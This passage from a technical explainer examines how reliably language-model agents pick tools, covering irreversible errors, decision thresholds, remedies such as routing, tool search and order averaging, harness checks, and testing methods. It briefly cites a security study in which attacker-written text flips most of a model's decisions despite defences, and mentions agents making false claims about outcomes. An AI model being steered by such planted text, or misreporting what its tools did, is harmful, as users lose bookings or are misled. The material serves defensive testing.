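At the measured rate, a task with ten choices has a 13% chance of at least one flip, but the uncertainty range is about 2.5% to 55%. The table therefore shows how quickly errors can accumulate, but it doesn't predict how often an assistant will fail.

Real errors are not independent either. A remark stays in the conversation and can affect several later choices, which would concentrate the errors in fewer tasks. A wrong call can also add misleading results to the context and make the next error more likely. But an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Xu and colleagues tested single choices within recorded conversations, not whole tasks, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these effects is strongest.

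### Calls that an agent can and cannot undo

The harm from a wrong choice depends on what the tool does. If the travel assistant searches instead of booking, the user loses a few seconds and can ask again. If it cancels a reservation by mistake, the hotel may give the room to someone else before anyone notices.

Accuracy doesn't capture this difference. Wu and Lim showed this with 240 decisions in which Jev chose from 25 actions. One of the wrong actions would have been correct if a single fact had been different. This action made an irreversible change in half of the decisions and only looked something up in the other half.

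| Result | Nearly right action makes an irreversible change | Nearly right action looks something up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Wrong choices that made an irreversible change | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Wrong choices that put off a necessary action | 5.8% | 12.5% |

Jev was about equally accurate whether or not the tempting alternative was an irreversible action, but it made six times as many irreversible mistakes when the alternative was irreversible. Like accuracy, the JevOut flip rates don't distinguish reversible mistakes from irreversible ones.

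A single threshold for all tools ignores this difference too. Suppose that asking the user costs A, in time and annoyance, and that a wrong call costs L. If the tool's probability p is accurate, running it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Running it is then better than asking only if:

p > 1 − A / L

If a mistaken search is twice as bad as an unnecessary question, the probability threshold for calling `search_hotels` should be 0.5. If a mistaken cancellation is fifty times as bad, the threshold for `cancel_booking` should be 0.98. A common threshold of 0.7 would be too strict for searches and far too lenient for cancellations.

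The formula assumes that p is the real chance that the tool is right. If a remark raised the probability of `cancel_booking` to 0.99 without giving the user any reason to cancel, the call would pass even the stricter threshold.

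## How to make tool choice steadier and how to test it

No published study seems to have tested a remedy against the kind of harmless remark that flipped tool choices in the JevOut experiment. The evidence for the remedies below comes from related problems, such as long tool lists and the order of options, so developers have to test any remedy on their own assistant.

### Giving the model less text

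The most direct way to stop a remark from misleading a model is to remove it before the model chooses a tool. A harness could send only the latest request, or have another model rewrite the conversation as a short statement such as "The user wants to book the second hotel". But the remark can mislead the rewriting model too, and the shorter text may lack the list that "the second hotel" refers to.

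In *ACE-Router*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and trained a router, the model that picks the tool, to use the dialogue history. They started with 627 tools and had a language model invent variations until they had 2,005, so that the router would learn to distinguish similar tools. GPT-4o then wrote conversations in which an assistant used these tools. Each tool call became a training example, with the preceding text as the input and the tool as the correct answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, on 15,092 of these examples.

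They tested the router on two benchmarks built around real tools, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark. Gemini-2.5-Pro did the rest of the work, no matter which model picked the tools.

| Model that picks the tools | MCP-Universe | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-Router | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| ACE-Router trained without history | about 48% | about 52% |
| ACE-Router trained without the invented tools | 47.1% | 44.0% |
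| Best general model on each benchmark | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 46.1% | 42.0% |

History helped, but training on the invented tools helped more. The MCP-Mark scores seem to come from about 50 tasks, so the router's 12-point lead over the best general model is a difference of about six tasks.

Conversation history helps only if a system can pick out the relevant part. Yao and colleagues also tested two sentence encoders, which pick the tool whose description is closest in meaning to the text. When they added the history to the request, one encoder's score on MCP-Universe fell from 41.0% to 35.2%, and the other's rose from 40.7% to 43.6%. They argue that a long conversation loses detail when an encoder compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers.

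Adding more unsuitable tools also had little effect on the router, which lost at most six points. The researchers did not add irrelevant remarks to the conversations, so we don't know whether a router trained this way would ignore the sister's long search. It might need specific training to do so, because conversations written by GPT-4o may contain fewer digressions than real ones.

### Showing the model fewer tools

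Tool search addresses the problems caused by long tool lists. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks most tools as deferred, so Claude initially sees only a search tool and a few tools it uses often. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a search query. Anthropic's servers return up to five matches by default and add their full schemas to the context, and Claude chooses among them.

In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, more than 50 tools bring the context to about 77,000 tokens before any work begins, compared with about 8,700 with tool search. In the company's internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks with these figures or say how many errors came from choosing the wrong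 tool. In an independent experiment on agents from three families of language models, *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) also found that loading tools selectively saved tokens (about 4,013), without an unacceptable loss in how often the agents found the tools they needed.

According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for current models, Claude's tool choices get worse once it has 30 to 50 tools. The documentation recommends ordinary tool calling for fewer than ten tools, so the travel assistant, which has three, would gain nothing from tool search.

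The search adds a delay, and if it misses the right tool, the model cannot choose it. The model also writes its search query after reading the same conversation, so a distracting remark could affect the query instead of the final choice. A search for "hotel" would probably return `search_hotels`, `book_hotel` and `cancel_booking`, so the model would still have to choose between similar tools, though from a shorter list.

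### Deciding on each tool separately

When a model picks one tool from a list, a remark can lead it to choose `search_hotels` over `book_hotel` even if `book_hotel` is no less suitable than before. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tests a method in which the model writes "yes" or "no" beside the name of every tool. The model does this in a separate step before replying to the user, and software then runs the tools marked "yes".

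They compared the method with ordinary tool calling in 6,400 trials on ten general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trials used 32 invented messages, half written to a music venue's customer service and half to a mental health assistant. Each model had seven or eight tools to choose from, and a trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set.

| Models | Ordinary tool calls | Separate yes or no |
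|---|---|---|
| All ten | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| Models with open weights | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| Models with closed weights | 79.6% | 90.2% |

The method used 905 tokens per trial, compared with 1,319, but each trial was a single call to the model, and a complete assistant needs another call to write its reply. The instructions also told the model to think about which tools were relevant before answering, so some of the gain may come from this reasoning rather than from the separate answers.

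When Johnson and colleagues had another model reword the instructions and tool descriptions, the new method's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 85.3%, while accuracy with ordinary calls rose from about 68% to 70%. They did not alter the users' messages, and no trial included earlier conversation or tool parameters, so the results don't show whether separate answers protect a model from distracting context.

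In the hotel example, the remark could lead the model to write "yes" beside both `book_hotel` and `search_hotels`. `book_hotel` would still be selected, but the harness would need a rule for which tool to run first. The answers also aren't fully independent, because the model reads its earlier answers as it writes later ones.

### Averaging over the order of the tools

AnyJev is open-source software that gets decisions from an ordinary language model by scoring labelled options, much like the plain Qwen scorer. To correct for order, it presents the list in every rotation, so that each option occupies each position once, and averages the logarithms of the resulting probabilities. In *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues show why this works if position adds a fixed amount to an option's score:

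score of option i in position j = c_i + b_j

Here c_i depends on the option and b_j on the position. Over a full set of rotations, every option appears in each position once, so the b_j terms add the same amount to every option's average and don't affect the choice.

Suppose the first position in the travel assistant's list adds 2.0 to a tool's score. The correct tool is `book_hotel`, and the scores before this addition are the same as earlier: 2.0 for `book_hotel`, 0.5 for `search_hotels` and −1.0 for `cancel_booking`.

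| Order of the tools | `book_hotel` | `search_hotels` | `cancel_booking` | Tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, book, cancel | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | `search_hotels` |
| Book, cancel, search | 4.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | `book_hotel` |
| Cancel, search, book | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | `book_hotel` |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.17 | −0.33 | `book_hotel` |
| Average after the remark about the sister | 2.67 | 3.17 | −0.33 | `search_hotels` |

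Averaging across the rotated orders removes the effect of position and restores `book_hotel`'s lead of 1.5. But the remark adds 2.0 to `search_hotels` in every order, so it also adds 2.0 to that tool's average. Rotation removes only effects that move from one tool to another as the list rotates.

The researchers tested eleven open general models on two tasks with 20 options each, sorting messages sent to a bank and sorting newsgroup posts. Averaging reduced the share of answers that changed when the list was reversed from 32.8% to 13.8% for the bank messages and from 33.4% to 18.3% for the newsgroup posts. Accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points, respectively. It did not improve measurably on a benchmark with two to six options, where position has less effect.

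Some dependence on order remains because the options also affect one another, and rotation keeps them in the same sequence. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares original and shuffled lists, and reports that the share of answers that AnyJev changed rose from 0.3% with two options to 10.3% with 20 in one series of tests, and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. Sorting the tools alphabetically before rotating them would give the same answer for any original order, but *IJev* (2026) points out that this answer can still depend on the sequence used. *IJev* proposes averaging, reordering the options by the result and averaging again.

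AnyJev's developers also tried to prevent the options from affecting one another by hiding each one from the others. Accuracy on an 18-option task fell from 63.3% to 4.2%, roughly chance, so the model evidently needed to compare the options.

Full averaging requires one pass through the model per tool. AnyJev can stop early when one option has a large enough lead. For one model, this reduced the number of passes from 18 to about 11 on one task and from 20 to 9 on another, with at most 1% of decisions likely to differ from the full average. Averaging would help Jev little, because the order of the options hardly affected it in Li's test. For interchangeable tools, the random choice that Blankenstein and colleagues tested also stops list order from favouring one company, and it needs less computation than averaging.

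### Voting over versions of the context

The same idea could apply to context. A harness could run the model on the full conversation, a version without asides, and a version with only the latest request and tool results, then take the majority choice. No published test of this seems to exist for tool choice.

The closest experiments repeat the same input. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three runs improved the accuracy of four models by at most two points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of tasks unanswered. Comparing runs was more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for finding correct ones.

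Repeating a call cannot correct an error that a model makes every time. Most of the JevOut additions that Xu and colleagues rechecked led Jev to the wrong option in all ten calls. *Nudge the Judge* (2026), a security study of programs that use Jev, found that a majority vote over three answers reduced the share of decisions that an attacker's text could flip only from 78.7% to 77.6%. Putting markers around untrusted text worked best of the seven defences tested, but an attacker's text could still flip 68.9% of decisions.

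Voting over different contexts could do better if the versions failed on different requests. If three versions each had an independent 10% chance of error, at least two would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Real versions share much of their text, so their errors would coincide more often. If the remark about the sister appeared in two of the three versions, the majority could still choose the search. A version missing the list of hotels and a misled version might also outvote a correct one. The method triples the number of calls, so a developer would have to show that it does better than spending the same money on a stronger model.

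### Checks outside the model

A harness can limit the damage from a wrong tool choice without making the choice steadier. It can offer only the tools that are valid in the current state, check a tool's preconditions just before running it, and ask the user to confirm an irreversible call.

| Check | A mistake it stops | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only valid tools | Cancelling when there is no booking | Searching again instead of booking |
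| Check preconditions | Booking a room that has just sold out | Booking a free room for the wrong user request |
| Confirm irreversible calls | Cancelling a trip the user wants to keep | An unnecessary search, which needs no confirmation |

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, describes explicit rules about which tools to use in each state as highly reliable for well-defined tasks. The rules take work to write and maintain, and a mistake in one can block the right tool. They also don't determine which tool to choose when two are valid. For example, after the travel assistant has shown a list of hotels, the rules allow it either to search again or to book.

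A check that allows only commands to existing devices can miss many wrong commands. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5, in software connected to a house and an office. Some requests named a device that the site did not have, so the models should have done nothing. The models still issued 70 commands for these requests, and the check would have allowed 53 of them (76%) because they named another device that the site did have.

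Other checks concern what happens after a call. If the travel assistant tries to book a room and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the assistant can't tell whether the booking went through. Trying again might reserve a second room. The harness can attach an identifier to the booking request so that the hotel's system recognises a repeat, or look up the booking before trying again.

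Wang measured the effect of such features by changing only the tool interface and keeping the tasks, models and deliberately introduced failures the same. Adding information about the effects of calls and safeguards against repeating them reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0 points. Verifying the final state reduced false claims about the outcome by 27.8 points, although this benefit varied widely between models. The tasks were designed to trigger these failures, so the benefit in ordinary use would be smaller if such failures are rare.

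Asking the user to confirm is the most useful check for a call such as `cancel_booking`, because it doesn't rely on the probability the model assigns to the call, which a misleading remark can raise above any threshold. The question should name the action and its object, as in "Cancel your hotel in Lisbon on Friday?" Asking before every search would waste the user's time and might lead them to approve requests without reading them.

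### Finding the stage that fails

The right remedy depends on which stage of a tool call goes wrong. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered one stage at a time in 15,456 cases, with light, medium and heavy versions of each alteration. It tested seven general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 48 basic tasks with 16 simulated tools.

| What the researchers altered | Average success | Most common source of failure |
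|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | – |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% | Wrong tool (89.1% of failures) |
| The user's request | 77.3% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Status and errors while a tool runs | 68.8% | Misjudged outcome of the call (97.6%) |
| The result a tool returns | 45.5% | Wrong values (91.7%) |

Together, the success rates and the shares of failures suggest that the models chose a wrong tool in about 20% of cases with altered requests and 7% of cases with altered tool descriptions. The altered requests were indirect, incomplete, contradictory or mixed with distracting text. Distracting text caused the most failures of the four, which fits the JevOut results and extends them to larger models that write their own calls. But the right tool can be unclear when a request is incomplete or contradictory, so not all of the 20% are clear errors.

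The low success rate for altered results may partly reflect cases that could no longer be solved, because the hardest alteration removed evidence from the result. When a person checked 60 of those cases, the answer was at least partly recoverable in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the heavily altered ones.

Two small trials with GPT-5.4 mini show why a fix should target the stage where the model fails. With altered tool names, the model completed 21 of 30 tasks. After the researchers put a clear alternative name beside each altered one, it completed all 30. With altered requests, it also completed 21 of 30, and an instruction to reason step by step about the arguments did not change the score. Zheng and colleagues had traced most of those failures to the choice of tool, so the instruction addressed a later step than the one that usually failed.

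Combined alterations did more harm than single ones. Average success was 44.8% across five selected pairs of medium alterations, compared with 62.1% for the harder alteration of each pair on its own. A developer who tests long tool lists and distracting remarks separately may therefore underestimate how often they cause errors together.

### A test on one's own assistant

A developer can adapt the JevOut method to real decisions. For each decision, the harness should save everything the model read, including the tool schemas and their order, along with the model's choice and any probabilities. People who haven't seen that choice then list every acceptable next tool, counting "no tool" as a possible answer.

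Before changing anything, the developer should run each input several times to measure ordinary variation, recording tool names and arguments separately. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that variation in the sequence of tools across repeated runs was a strong sign of failure, while variation in arguments was not. Many argument differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals.

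The next step is to add text that doesn't change which tool is right. The additions should include remarks from the assistant's past conversations, to reflect what users really say, and sentences written to favour a particular wrong tool, to show how bad the errors can get. Testers should report results for the two groups separately. People should check each altered input in the same way, and drop or relabel it if the addition makes another tool reasonable. Lan and colleagues found that unchecked additions can inflate the failure rate. Moving a remark to other parts of the context shows where it causes the most errors.

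The test also needs additions that should change the choice, such as "Actually, search again, I'm coming on Saturday". Otherwise a model that ignored everything after the first sentence would look perfectly stable.

Because losses and gains can cancel out, the results need a count for each item. An invented test of 200 tool choices shows what to record:

| Result | Same text run twice | Before and after a remark |
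|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 158 | 146 |
| Right, then wrong | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong both times | 38 | 32 |

The remark lowers the score from 80% to 77%. McNemar's test, which Kasnesis and colleagues used to compare models, checks whether such a drop could be chance. It uses only the 22 items whose outcome changed, 14 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. A fair coin would split 22 items at least that unevenly about 29% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence of harm. But simply repeating the text changed the outcome on only four items, so the assistant is clearly sensitive to the remark even though its average score barely changes. Switches from one wrong tool to another would add to the 22, and switches to irreversible tools should be counted separately.

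If the model provides probabilities, the developer can track the log margin from the JevOut experiment and look for remarks that bring a wrong tool much closer to being chosen. If it doesn't, the developer can use a rougher measure, the share of repeated calls that go to each tool. Running the whole test with and without a remedy then shows whether the remedy increases the right tool's lead or only makes the model less responsive to new instructions.

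### How many trials are enough

A short test with no flips proves little. If the true flip rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% for a rate of 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

About 300 trials without a flip are therefore enough. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives an upper limit of 3% on the flip rate after 100 trials without a flip. Each flip raises the number of trials needed.

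| Flips found | Trials needed to put the rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Zhang and colleagues used the same calculation to decide when AnyJev could safely skip rotations. They too note that 300 cases can support a 1% limit only if there are no disagreements.

Only correct choices can flip to wrong ones, so testing an assistant that is right 80% of the time takes about 374 recorded decisions to get 299 trials. Adding ten remarks to each of 30 conversations doesn't produce 300 independent trials, because when a conversation has a clear answer, the assistant will probably still choose correctly with any of the ten. Developers who change the assistant after seeing the results need fresh conversations for the final test, since they may have fixed only the cases they saw.

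The limit applies to additions like those in the test. If ordinary remarks drawn at random from users' messages cause no flips in 300 trials, that is good evidence that such remarks rarely mislead the assistant. Someone who tried dozens of sentences on each choice might still find one that flips it. An assistant that handles long tasks may need a stricter limit, because errors add up. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a flip.
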